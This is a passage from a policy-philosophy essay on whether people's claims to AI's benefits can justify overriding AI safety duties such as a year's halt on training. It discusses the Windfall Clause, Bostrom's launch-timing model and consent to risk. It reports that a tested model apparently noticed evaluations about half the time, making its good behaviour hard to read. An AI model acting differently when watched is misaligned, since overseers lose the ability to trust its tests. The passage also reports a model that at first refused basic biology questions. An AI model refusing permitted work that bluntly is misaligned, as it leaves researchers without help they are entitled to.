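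The framework answers all five questions. The company owes WHO an agreed share of its vaccine once a pandemic begins, and the standard contract provides for arbitration. But a patient in Jakarta has no claim against the company, since the contract is with WHO. The contracts are also untested in an emergency, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009. That year the Australian government made the domestic manufacturer CSL supply Australians before exporting vaccine to the United States, and other governments may do the same in the next pandemic.

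The model could work for AI wherever developers need something that other people control. If the hospitals in Ana's country pooled their medical scans, they could release them only to developers who agreed to supply any resulting tool at a low price. A farmers' cooperative with thousands of recorded calls in Joseph's language could ask for a cheap adviser in return for the recordings. The hospitals or the cooperative would hold the claim, unless the contract also gave one to their patients or members.

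### The Pandemic Agreement

During the Covid-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over while poorer countries waited. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to prevent this from happening again. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, each participating manufacturer would aim to provide WHO with 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests as it makes them during a pandemic, donating at least 10% of its production and providing the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) reports that a fixed percentage was one of developing countries' main requests.

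The duty in WHO's Pandemic Agreement isn't in force, and it would apply only to manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO. States can't sign the agreement until they approve an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them (WHO, 2025). It will then take effect after 60 ratifications (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). The annex was due in May 2026, but nine rounds of talks have failed to produce one (news.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*), and the new target is May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Even once in effect, the agreement won't bind the United States, which decided to leave WHO (BBC, *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*).

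States already accept the principle that those who share pathogens should benefit from the results. They disagree about how to turn it into duties, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). (Despite the headline, no state can sign the treaty yet.) Rich countries want scientists everywhere to have quick access to data about new pathogens. They have a good precedent from January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus and vaccine makers could start work almost at once. Many poorer countries want firm guarantees that they will receive the products. Some propose a database open only to users who sign a contract with WHO.

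*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators are also still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, whether to leave out influenza, and which laboratories and databases should take part. Governments that agree on the aim have spent eighteen months on these disputes about who owes what. An agreement to share "the benefits of AI" would probably take longer, because those benefits are much harder to count than doses of vaccine.

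Article 9(5), a less prominent provision, may be easier to copy. It requires each state to have a policy on attaching conditions to public money for pandemic research. The conditions could require companies to offer affordable prices, for example, or to license their products to manufacturers in developing countries. A government that gave an AI developer money or computing time could likewise require the developer to give hospitals cheap access to the resulting model. Ana's hospital might then have a claim against the developer, but only if the developer finished the model.

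### The Windfall Clause

The best-known scheme for AI shares out money. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a contract in advance to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous. By a windfall they mean annual profits, before income tax, of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They illustrate the clause with brackets that work like those of an income tax, so each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket:

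| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| 10–100% | 50% |

Suppose that in 2060 gross world product is $268 trillion and a company makes $5 trillion in profit (all in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, about 9.8% of its profits.

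Most companies would never owe anything. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil producer Saudi Aramco was the only company they knew of whose profits reached even the 1% bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product.

The company would owe the money to a *distributor*, an organisation set up to spend it for the common good, which could sue if the company didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how to divide the money, and suggest that some or all individuals might be allowed to challenge the distributor's decisions in court. If $488 billion a year were shared equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49 a year. That would pay for a lot of telephone advice, so Joseph's grandchildren might benefit from the clause. But the clause wouldn't help Ana, because no windfall will come in time and the contract doesn't oblige anyone to do medical research.

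#### Why a company might not pay

No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, and a company that did would have strong reasons to get out of it later. In a 2020 critique, posted online as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year. He must have had a stricter clause in mind, because with the brackets above and a gross world product of $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion. It could still rationally spend up to that amount to escape the clause.

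O'Keefe and colleagues address some of the obvious ways a company could evade the clause. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the clause could cover the subsidiary's profits too. If it sold its AI systems to a company that hadn't signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, gives a less optimistic view of enforcement under English law. Suppose a developer breaks the contract early by selling its technology cheaply to an outsider. The distributor has lost its chance of a share in future profits, but a judge may regard that chance as "remote speculation" and award nothing for it. The judge also will not order the developer to perform the contract if that would break its agreement with a buyer who acted in good faith, or if the distributor gave nothing in return for the developer's promise.

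The post concludes that a developer would usually be better off breaking the contract. If it owed $488 billion but had only a 40% chance of losing in court, its expected bill would be about $195 billion plus legal fees. The post recommends that the distributor give the developer something in return. It also recommends that the developer promise shares instead of cash, because judges are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique. It doesn't describe any of its remedies as foolproof.

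This worry is more convincing before the windfall than after it. Once a company's accounts show a profit of $5 trillion, a judge can calculate what it owes from the brackets without guessing about the future of AI. Collecting half a trillion dollars from one of the most powerful organisations in the world would be a more serious problem for the distributor.

A company can also abandon its commitment before it owes any large sum. O'Keefe and colleagues compared one version of their clause to OpenAI's cap on profits, which limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times their investment. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract with an independent distributor would have been harder to undo, because OpenAI would have needed the distributor's consent.

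### Wealth funds and public computing

Governments could tax the windfall instead, and in a shorter paper of the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accept that this might be better overall. They defend the clause by arguing that it needs only the companies' agreement and that the money could go to people in other countries. Taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, so Joseph would probably get little from a tax on profits made in California.

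In October 2025 Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies among policy ideas for study. Alaska has a similar fund for its oil revenue, and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the next year the state's supreme court upheld the cut because dividends depend on the legislature's annual budget. Alaskans therefore have a claim to the dividend only after politicians have set its size. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could give people a firmer claim if the law fixed each person's share and let them enforce it, but they would have to live in a country with such a fund.

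Several governments have decided to provide computing power, and some of their schemes have become law or begun operating. India's government offers Indian researchers and start-ups subsidised use of more than 38,000 specialised processors. A start-up could use them to build an AI adviser for farmers, but farmers have no right to require any start-up to do so. California's AI safety law of September 2025 set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group must report by January 2027, but the whole provision depends on the legislature funding it. So the law creates at most a duty to produce a plan, and does not oblige the state to give anyone access to computing power.

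The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries, and in February 2026 he asked for $3 billion to start it. Contributions would be voluntary, so a government would owe the fund nothing until it pledged money. Even then, the fund would have to decide whether to spend any of it on farmers like Joseph.

### O'Neill's warning about providers

O'Neill wants duties to be definite, but in *The Dark Side of Human Rights* she also worries about how governments' efforts to define them affect the people who must carry them out. A government that has promised healthcare will want to check on its doctors, so it sets targets, demands records and invites complaints. Doctors then spend less time with patients and more on protecting themselves from blame, and some leave. Making the right to healthcare more precise can therefore leave fewer people to fulfil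 it.

AI companies can leave a country more easily than doctors can. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. If Joseph's government ordered every AI company to provide free advice in all of the country's languages, a foreign developer with few paying customers there might block users in the country. Joseph would then lose access even to the general chatbot that was available to him before.

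A government can reduce this risk by keeping the duty and paying someone else to do the work. Under the imaginary Advice for Farmers Act, the ministry owes Joseph the service whether or not any particular company wants to supply it. The ministry could invite bids, and a company that found the terms too strict wouldn't bid. This seems best for Joseph, although a poor state may not be able to afford it.

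Under the influenza framework, companies have a different reason to accept obligations, which is that they need the virus samples. But the obligations can't be much greater than the samples are worth to them. Rich countries worry that strict conditions on pathogen data would slow vaccine development, which is a version of O'Neill's argument.

Voluntary licences can also help. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body, persuades drug companies to license their products to other manufacturers. It reports that more than 52 billion doses have been delivered under its licences (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026). Drug companies don't have to join, but once a company has granted a licence, the manufacturer can hold it to the terms. An AI developer could license a model to a local firm in the same way.

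The Windfall Clause deals with the problem by requiring almost nothing until a company is immensely rich, but it may still affect investment. A project that returns 12% a year would return 9.6% to a company in the 20% bracket, ignoring tax, so a company that needs at least 10% would drop it. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that investors might prefer a rival that hadn't signed. They suggest that the company could donate shares instead of cash and issue new investors shares that are paid first.

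*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a mathematical model of companies racing to build powerful AI. In the model, companies gain from signing a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and they sign more often when the race is more dangerous. The lack of signatures so far suggests that real companies see the matter differently, or perhaps that nobody has pressed them hard to sign.

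All these answers let the provider choose whether to accept the duty, which is also their main limitation. A developer that refuses every contract and licence owes Joseph nothing under any of them. Only a state can impose a duty on an unwilling company, and doing so runs the risk O'Neill describes.

### A duty to build something new

When a company signs an influenza contract, the vaccine for the next pandemic doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows which virus will cause that pandemic. So people can assign duties over things that nobody has made. But the company promises only a 10% share of the vaccine it produces, so if it produces none, it owes none. The Pandemic Agreement would work the same way, and the Windfall Clause applies the same approach to profits. None of these schemes would have required OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and none would require any developer to train the model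 that might help Ana.

Governments sometimes promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, without obliging anyone to make it. In 2009 a group of governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, if companies developed suitable ones. The donors took on a duty to pay, but companies could choose whether to develop the vaccines. A similar pledge for a treatment for Ana's disease might attract a developer, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to develop the treatment.

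To create a duty to build, Ana's health ministry would have to commission something. It could sign a contract that requires a developer to train a model on data about her disease by the end of next year, or pay a penalty. That would settle the five questions, and the contract could even allow registered patients to sue. O'Neill objects to the idea that Ana already has such a claim, but her argument doesn't rule out creating one by contract.

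However, the contract could promise only an attempt to find a cure. French lawyers distinguish an obligation to achieve a result from an obligation to make a proper effort, and a doctor normally has only the second. A developer could still promise to train the model and give it to researchers by a certain date.

The contract also wouldn't protect Ana from an official halt. Courts generally don't make a company do something that the law has since forbidden, so the halt would excuse the developer for as long as it lasted. The ministry might have to compensate the developer if the contract said so. Parliament would have to exempt the project from any future restriction to give Ana a claim that survived a halt. It would then be committing itself to let the training continue before anybody knew what the model could do.

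## Whether a claim that binds no one can override duties of safety

A *safety duty* is a duty not to expose people to grave risk from AI, or to protect them from such risk. No parliament has promised to exempt Ana's model from future restrictions, and nobody yet owes her the model. An opponent of the halt may reply that a dying woman's right to a cure is important enough to override safety duties, even if nobody has settled who must provide it.

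### How rights conflict

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's 1989 article *Rights in Conflict* gives a standard account, on which two rights conflict when nobody can carry out both of the duties they impose. Suppose a midwife has promised two women that she will attend their births, and both go into labour on the same night in different towns. Their rights conflict because she can't keep both promises. If she had promised only one of them, the other might need her just as badly, but their rights wouldn't conflict.

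This gives a short argument against putting Ana's claim before safety:

- P1: A right can override a duty only by imposing another duty that conflicts with it.
- P2: A claim to AI's benefits that binds no one imposes no duty.
- Conclusion: Such a claim can't override a safety duty.

P2 is true almost by definition. P1 is open to doubt, because some rights seem to work by giving permission. A woman is permitted to injure an attacker in self-defense, although her right to do so doesn't oblige anyone to help her. But the attacker made himself liable to injury by attacking her, and the people whom a training run would endanger haven't attacked Ana. Ana's right to defend herself therefore can't permit a developer to endanger them.

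Waldron's account also allows one right to give rise to many duties. His chapter *Rights and human rights* uses the example of the right not to be tortured. It binds anyone who might be in a position to torture, but other people may have a duty to investigate allegations, or to train the police so that torture becomes less likely. He calls these "waves of duties". Ana's right to science might also give rise to several duties. If her health ministry owes her a research plan, that duty could conflict with a safety duty when the government needs its last ten million pounds for both the plan and AI inspectors. But the ministry can follow its plan with existing models while frontier training stops, so its duty doesn't conflict with the halt. A duty to Ana would conflict with the halt only if it required the training run itself.

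### Four cases

The argument depends on whether each duty is assigned. There are four possible combinations.

| Duty to provide the benefit | Safety duty | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Assigned | A ministry has contracted to give Ana's doctors a model by December, but the law forbids the developer to train it until it passes a safety test. | The duties conflict, and somebody has to weigh them. |
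| Unassigned | Assigned | Ana hopes that some developer will train a useful model, but the law forbids the run. | No duty to Ana conflicts with the safety duty, which stands. |
| Assigned | Unassigned | A ministry owes Joseph telephone advice by 1 March, and a minister says that society should be more careful with AI. | The ministry still owes Joseph the advice. |
| Unassigned | Unassigned | Ana hopes for a model, and other people hope that somebody will make AI safer. | No right settles the matter, and people have to compare the interests on each side. |

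When the ministry has a contract and the law forbids the run, the safety duty doesn't automatically take priority. A trivial risk might not justify leaving patients without a model the ministry had promised them. If the safety duty does take priority, the ministry may still owe Ana compensation or another attempt to help her. An official who refuses to approve a finished scanning tool also has an assigned duty to the patient whose hospital can't use it, since the official may not block her treatment without good reason.

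Ana's situation under the halt is different, because no one owes her the run. If the developer has a safety duty not to carry it out, she has no right that could override that duty.

When nobody has assigned the safety duty, a minister can't withdraw Joseph's telephone adviser merely by saying that AI is dangerous in general. She would have to show that the adviser endangers someone, or that some other duty requires her to withdraw it.

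### Whether safety claims fail the same test

An opponent of restrictions can apply O'Neill's question to safety and ask who owes people protection from AI. Several companies, their investors, chip makers and governments contribute to the danger. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that none of the companies wants to slow down first because, for every week that one holds back, its rivals can release a better model and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

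The state's duty to protect people from AI is mostly second-order, so by O'Neill's reasoning people may have at most a right to have their state make arrangements about AI risk. "Everyone has a right to be safe from AI" would then be a manifesto right, like "everyone has a right to AI's benefits".

#### The duty not to endanger others

The first answer is that the duty not to endanger others is a duty to refrain, so it binds every developer without anyone having to assign it. If a company trains a model that escapes its control and kills people, the company wrongs them whether or not any law required it to be careful.

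Each company has this duty, however many others there are. If ten factories pour solvent into a river, none is excused because the other nine do it too. A harder case is a developer that believes a careless rival will build the same system next month anyway, since its own restraint might barely reduce the danger. But a driver still endangers pedestrians if he joins a street race because the others drive worse than he does. He might have a defence if his presence slowed the others down, but he would need good evidence for that.

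A more serious difficulty is that ordinary life is full of small risks. If it were always wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent, nobody could drive to work. So the duty must be to avoid imposing risks that are too grave or inadequately justified, and people disagree about which risks those are. A training run with a one in a billion chance of killing everyone would cause about eight expected deaths, comparable to the expected deaths from some industrial projects that most people accept. A one in ten chance of killing everyone is far greater than any risk an ordinary industry is allowed to impose on its neighbours.

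Developers usually don't know how likely a system is to cause grave harm. According to Rodriguez, the researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it detected about half the time that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. They told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. That doesn't show that the release was dangerous, but not knowing whether a building is empty doesn't entitle a demolition firm to blow it up. If there is reason to suspect a grave danger, a developer owes people at least a serious attempt to find out whether it exists.

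This answer succeeds against developers, and it also bears on Ana's complaint that the halt stops a willing provider. If a run would breach a duty that the developer already owes everyone, the developer was never at liberty to carry it out, so Ana can't demand that the state allow it. But a halt on *all* frontier training will probably also stop some runs that wouldn't have endangered anyone, and the regulator needs a further justification for stopping those.

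#### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, and they use it to interpret the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. On their view, the lack of scientific agreement about AI risk can't excuse a state for doing nothing.

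They don't claim extinction is likely. They say most of the experts who warn of it think the probability is unclear and nobody can rule out the danger. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty deal with other risks and don't directly address extinction.

Their argument assigns the second-order duty to states, which is better than saying that humanity should be careful. It also applies more easily to the United States, which hasn't ratified the covenant that contains the right to science. The United States did ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) in 1992, and Article 6 of that treaty protects the right to life. China, the other leading AI power, has ratified the covenant that contains the right to science but has only signed the ICCPR.

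The legal case still has weak points. A state could reject Druzin and colleagues' claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle, and they acknowledge that lawyers dispute its exact legal limits. Besson explains that duties of precaution and prevention require a state to make a reasonable effort, not to guarantee safety. A state breaches them only if it knew or should have known about the risk and was able to do something about it. She adds that in human rights law these duties usually apply only to risks of "real" and "immediate" harm. Supporters of a halt could plausibly say that a model about to help criminals make a virus poses such a risk, but this is harder to say about a system that might escape human control after several more generations of research.

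Ana also has a right to life. In 2018 the United Nations committee that interprets the treaty said that states should take appropriate measures against general threats to life, including life-threatening diseases. If the right obliges her government to do something reasonable about AI risk, it presumably obliges it to do something reasonable about disease too. But it doesn't follow in either case that the state owes anyone a particular measure by a particular date. A healthy person in Manchester probably has no right under the treaty to a twelve-month halt, just as Ana has no right to a training run. Either of them would also struggle to hold the American government responsible, because it disputes that the treaty protects people abroad.

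The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who claims a right to this particular halt, but it doesn't save Ana's claim. A regulator may order a halt without owing people one, provided it has the legal power, a good enough reason, and no duty that forbids the order. If nobody had assigned either the duty to provide the benefit or the safety duty, the regulator could still halt the training because of the interests involved, and Ana would have to argue about those interests.

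### Interests without rights

Those interests are very large. Suppose Joseph's neighbour, who owes Ana nothing, drives her to hospital when she is too ill to take the bus. The drive exposes pedestrians to a slight risk of death that none of them has agreed to. He still doesn't wrong them, partly because she needs to get there. If he were drunk, her need wouldn't make the drive acceptable, except perhaps in the most desperate case.

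So a person's interest can help make a risk reasonable even if no one owes that person anything. This limits the argument from Waldron. Ana's unassigned claim can't override a safety duty, but her interest in a cure may affect how much risk a developer can impose without breaching that duty. An opponent of restrictions can then argue, without appealing to rights, that the benefits of AI are so large that even a high risk is reasonable.

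### Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, makes an argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now living will die eventually.

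In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine permanently lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching now increases life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

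(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. With a much smaller gain, from 40 years to 60, the cut-off falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The 97% doesn't mean that people should accept such a risk when they could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom's next model adds waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ the rate after a successful one, p₀ the risk of failure if the launch happens now, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The best time to wait is then

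t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people go on dying in the meantime.

Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.105. The best wait is about eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and a little over nine years if it is 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, because at that point another year of research would save fewer people than would die during that year.

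Bostrom also finds that longer waits become better if people care less about years in the distant future, though shorter waits can become better if life after the launch is also far more pleasant. Longer waits are also better if people would rather not gamble the life they have on a very long one. He finds that adding these considerations rarely leads to very long delays.

Bostrom divides the wait before launch into two periods. Before anyone has a system capable of general human-level work, safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so a month of work should improve safety much more than it would have earlier. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. A halt on training today would fall in the first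 period, when he expects it to improve safety less.

#### Patients and the poor

Bostrom also thinks the best launch date differs between people. The old and the sick are more likely to die during a delay, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. He concludes that both groups should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that the best date for society is also earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst-off. Ana and Joseph fit his description very well.

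He sometimes expresses this by saying that the worse-off have a "stronger claim" to benefits, meaning that a planner should give their interests more weight, not that some agent owes them a launch. His paper makes the best available case for beneficiaries, and that case doesn't depend on the rights that opponents of restrictions have failed to establish.

But in his model a successful launch extends everyone's life, and he says that how the benefits are distributed between countries and individuals is outside the paper's scope. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment and the rest still have 40 years. Average life expectancy after a success is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, so launching increases the average if the risk is below about 77%. Nine people in ten would be accepting up to a 77% chance of death without gaining any years. Joseph could easily be one of them, and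 he would bear the risk from the day of the launch, when nobody would yet owe him the treatment.

The model's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. The rate is lower because most people are not yet near the age at which they are likely to die. Using 0.78% for the near future and leaving the other numbers unchanged, a short wait is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6%, rather than 19%.

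Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case against pauses in general. He says the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and its online preface advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He does warn that a pause could go wrong in many ways. For example, it could push research towards less careful countries or into military programmes, or let computing power accumulate so that progress is more explosive once the pause ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a company ahead of its rivals to pause voluntarily and use its lead for extra precautions. He worries more about a government moratorium, because it might outlast its purpose.

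#### What critics say

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that people care about much more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit adds that the surgery comparison has a planner decide on the operation and leaves out what the patient wants. Other commenters say that Bostrom ignores outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and gives too little attention to other ways of extending life.

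Bostrom replies that he treats the paper's moral view as only one part of a more complex view. He thinks it useful to work out what that part implies. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait better for people alive today.

That reply is a fair defence of the paper, but it limits how far an opponent of the halt can rely on the paper. If the view is only one consideration among several, a launch that it favours may still be wrong. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), suggests that the acceptable risk depends heavily on whose interests count. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but found that people who cared about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. Developers who decide for themselves would therefore probably take risks that are too high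 by everyone else's standards.

### A year's halt in numbers

The twelve-month halt raises a smaller question than Bostrom's. Readers can test it by repeating the earlier calculation about a million lost lives with different figures.

Suppose the halt delays some medical discoveries by a year, and 50,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. To save as many lives as it loses, on average, the halt has to reduce extinction risk by 50,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is 0.000625 percentage points, or one chance in 160,000. If 30 million people die because of the delay, it has to reduce the risk by 0.375 percentage points, or about one chance in 267. Both death tolls are invented. The second is nearly half of all the deaths in the world in a year, so it would be plausible only if AI were about to transform medicine almost everywhere.

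Two arguments favor a number nearer the first. The physician Emilia Javorsky, a guest on Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026), disputes the promise that superintelligence would cure cancer. Rodriguez notes that researchers could keep using today's models during a halt and have barely begun to make the most of them. But nobody has a reliable estimate, and someone who believes that AI will soon end most disease could reasonably choose a number nearer the second.

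The answer also depends on how large the danger is. If the total risk of extinction from AI were 0.1%, a halt that forgoes 30 million lives could remove all of it and still not break even. A halt that forgoes 50,000 lives would break even by removing less than a hundredth of that risk. Evan Hubinger thinks the total is at least 10%. At 10%, even the halt that forgoes 30 million lives would break even by removing less than a twentieth of the risk.

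A halt might make things worse in the ways Bostrom describes. Suppose it has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 0.5 percentage points and a 40% chance of increasing it by 0.4. The expected reduction is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.14 percentage points, or 11.2 million lives. This outweighs the loss if the halt means forgoing the chance to save 50,000 lives, but not if it means forgoing the chance to save 30 million.

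Some people would also count the future generations who will never exist if humanity dies out, which would make the required reduction far smaller. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that if AI systems replaced humanity, intelligent life from Earth could still spread through the universe. On that view, human extinction would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not an astronomical loss. The sum above counts only those eight billion, so supporters of a halt can use it without winning this argument.

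A government can use the sum to judge whether a halt is likely to save more lives than it loses. Ana's life counts in the sum whether or not she has a right, as does the life of anyone AI might kill. But a positive total doesn't by itself show that a developer may impose a risk. Suppose a training run would save 30 million lives and raise the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points, which amounts to 24 million expected deaths and so an expected net gain of six million lives. The run would also give everyone on Earth a one in 333 chance of being killed by a company they may never have heard of. If people have a right not to have others endanger them so gravely, a net gain of six million lives might not justify the run, just as saving five patients doesn't justify taking one visitor's organs.

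Bostrom could answer that the organ case is different because the visitor gains nothing, whereas everyone might gain from superintelligence. People sometimes have reason to accept a serious risk for a large enough benefit to themselves, but then it matters whether they have accepted it.

### Whether a beneficiary can accept the risk for others

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse.

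If Ana is in the taxi and the five minutes decide whether she reaches hospital alive, she could quite reasonably accept a 1% chance of death. But if a stranger is sitting beside her, the driver needs his permission too. Her need gives the stranger a reason to agree, perhaps a strong one, and he may be selfish if he refuses, but it doesn't give her the authority to accept the risk for him. Bostrom's surgery differs from an ordinary operation in the same way, because other people undergo it along with the patient who consents.

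If everyone had to agree, one person could stop any new technology. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, and proposes consent from a solid majority of the world's population instead. He complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to a thousand. That is a guess about public opinion, and Bostrom might say that people haven't thought carefully about how soon they will die anyway.

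A majority vote wouldn't fully settle the moral question. If most passengers on a bus vote to jump the bridge, the driver still endangers those who voted no. Yet governments regularly make such decisions about roads and power stations, and a fair public procedure is a better authority for them than a company's own calculation. The case for it gets stronger as the risk grows.

Ana can object that nobody asked her to consent to the halt, which may lead to her death. But her position differs from that of the stranger in the taxi, who already has a claim that others not endanger his life. Ana has no claim to a model that nobody has trained, so the regulator doesn't need her to waive one. It should still consult patients, because it can't properly judge the harm a halt would do without knowing what they stand to lose.

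Patients also disagree about how fast AI should advance. In June 2026 Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who uses AI in medical research, wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* for The Atlantic. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35, and her risk of breast cancer would rise to one in four by the age of 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Dario Amodei, once Pierson's mentor, has predicted that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95%, but she still hopes the creation of superhuman AI will be delayed.

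Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect a cure soon. She points out that AI makes progress fastest where it can practise endlessly, as in chess, but cancer researchers have limited data and can't experiment freely on patients. She says she would cheer for the arrival of more powerful systems if curing cancer were their only effect. She wants them to come more slowly because they will have many other effects, and she thinks institutions aren't ready. She describes how Anthropic, fearing that its Fable 5 model might help someone make biological weapons, at first blocked it from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A developer that took longer to make a model safe might not need to restrict it so bluntly.

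Pierson's essay gives the view of one unusually well-informed person, and most patients might well disagree with her if polled. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that many of them should prefer speed, at least if they think only of themselves. Pierson can give up her own chance of an earlier cure but not Ana's, so a government couldn't cite her essay as patients' consent to a halt. Nor could a developer cite Ana's desperation as Pierson's consent to the risk.
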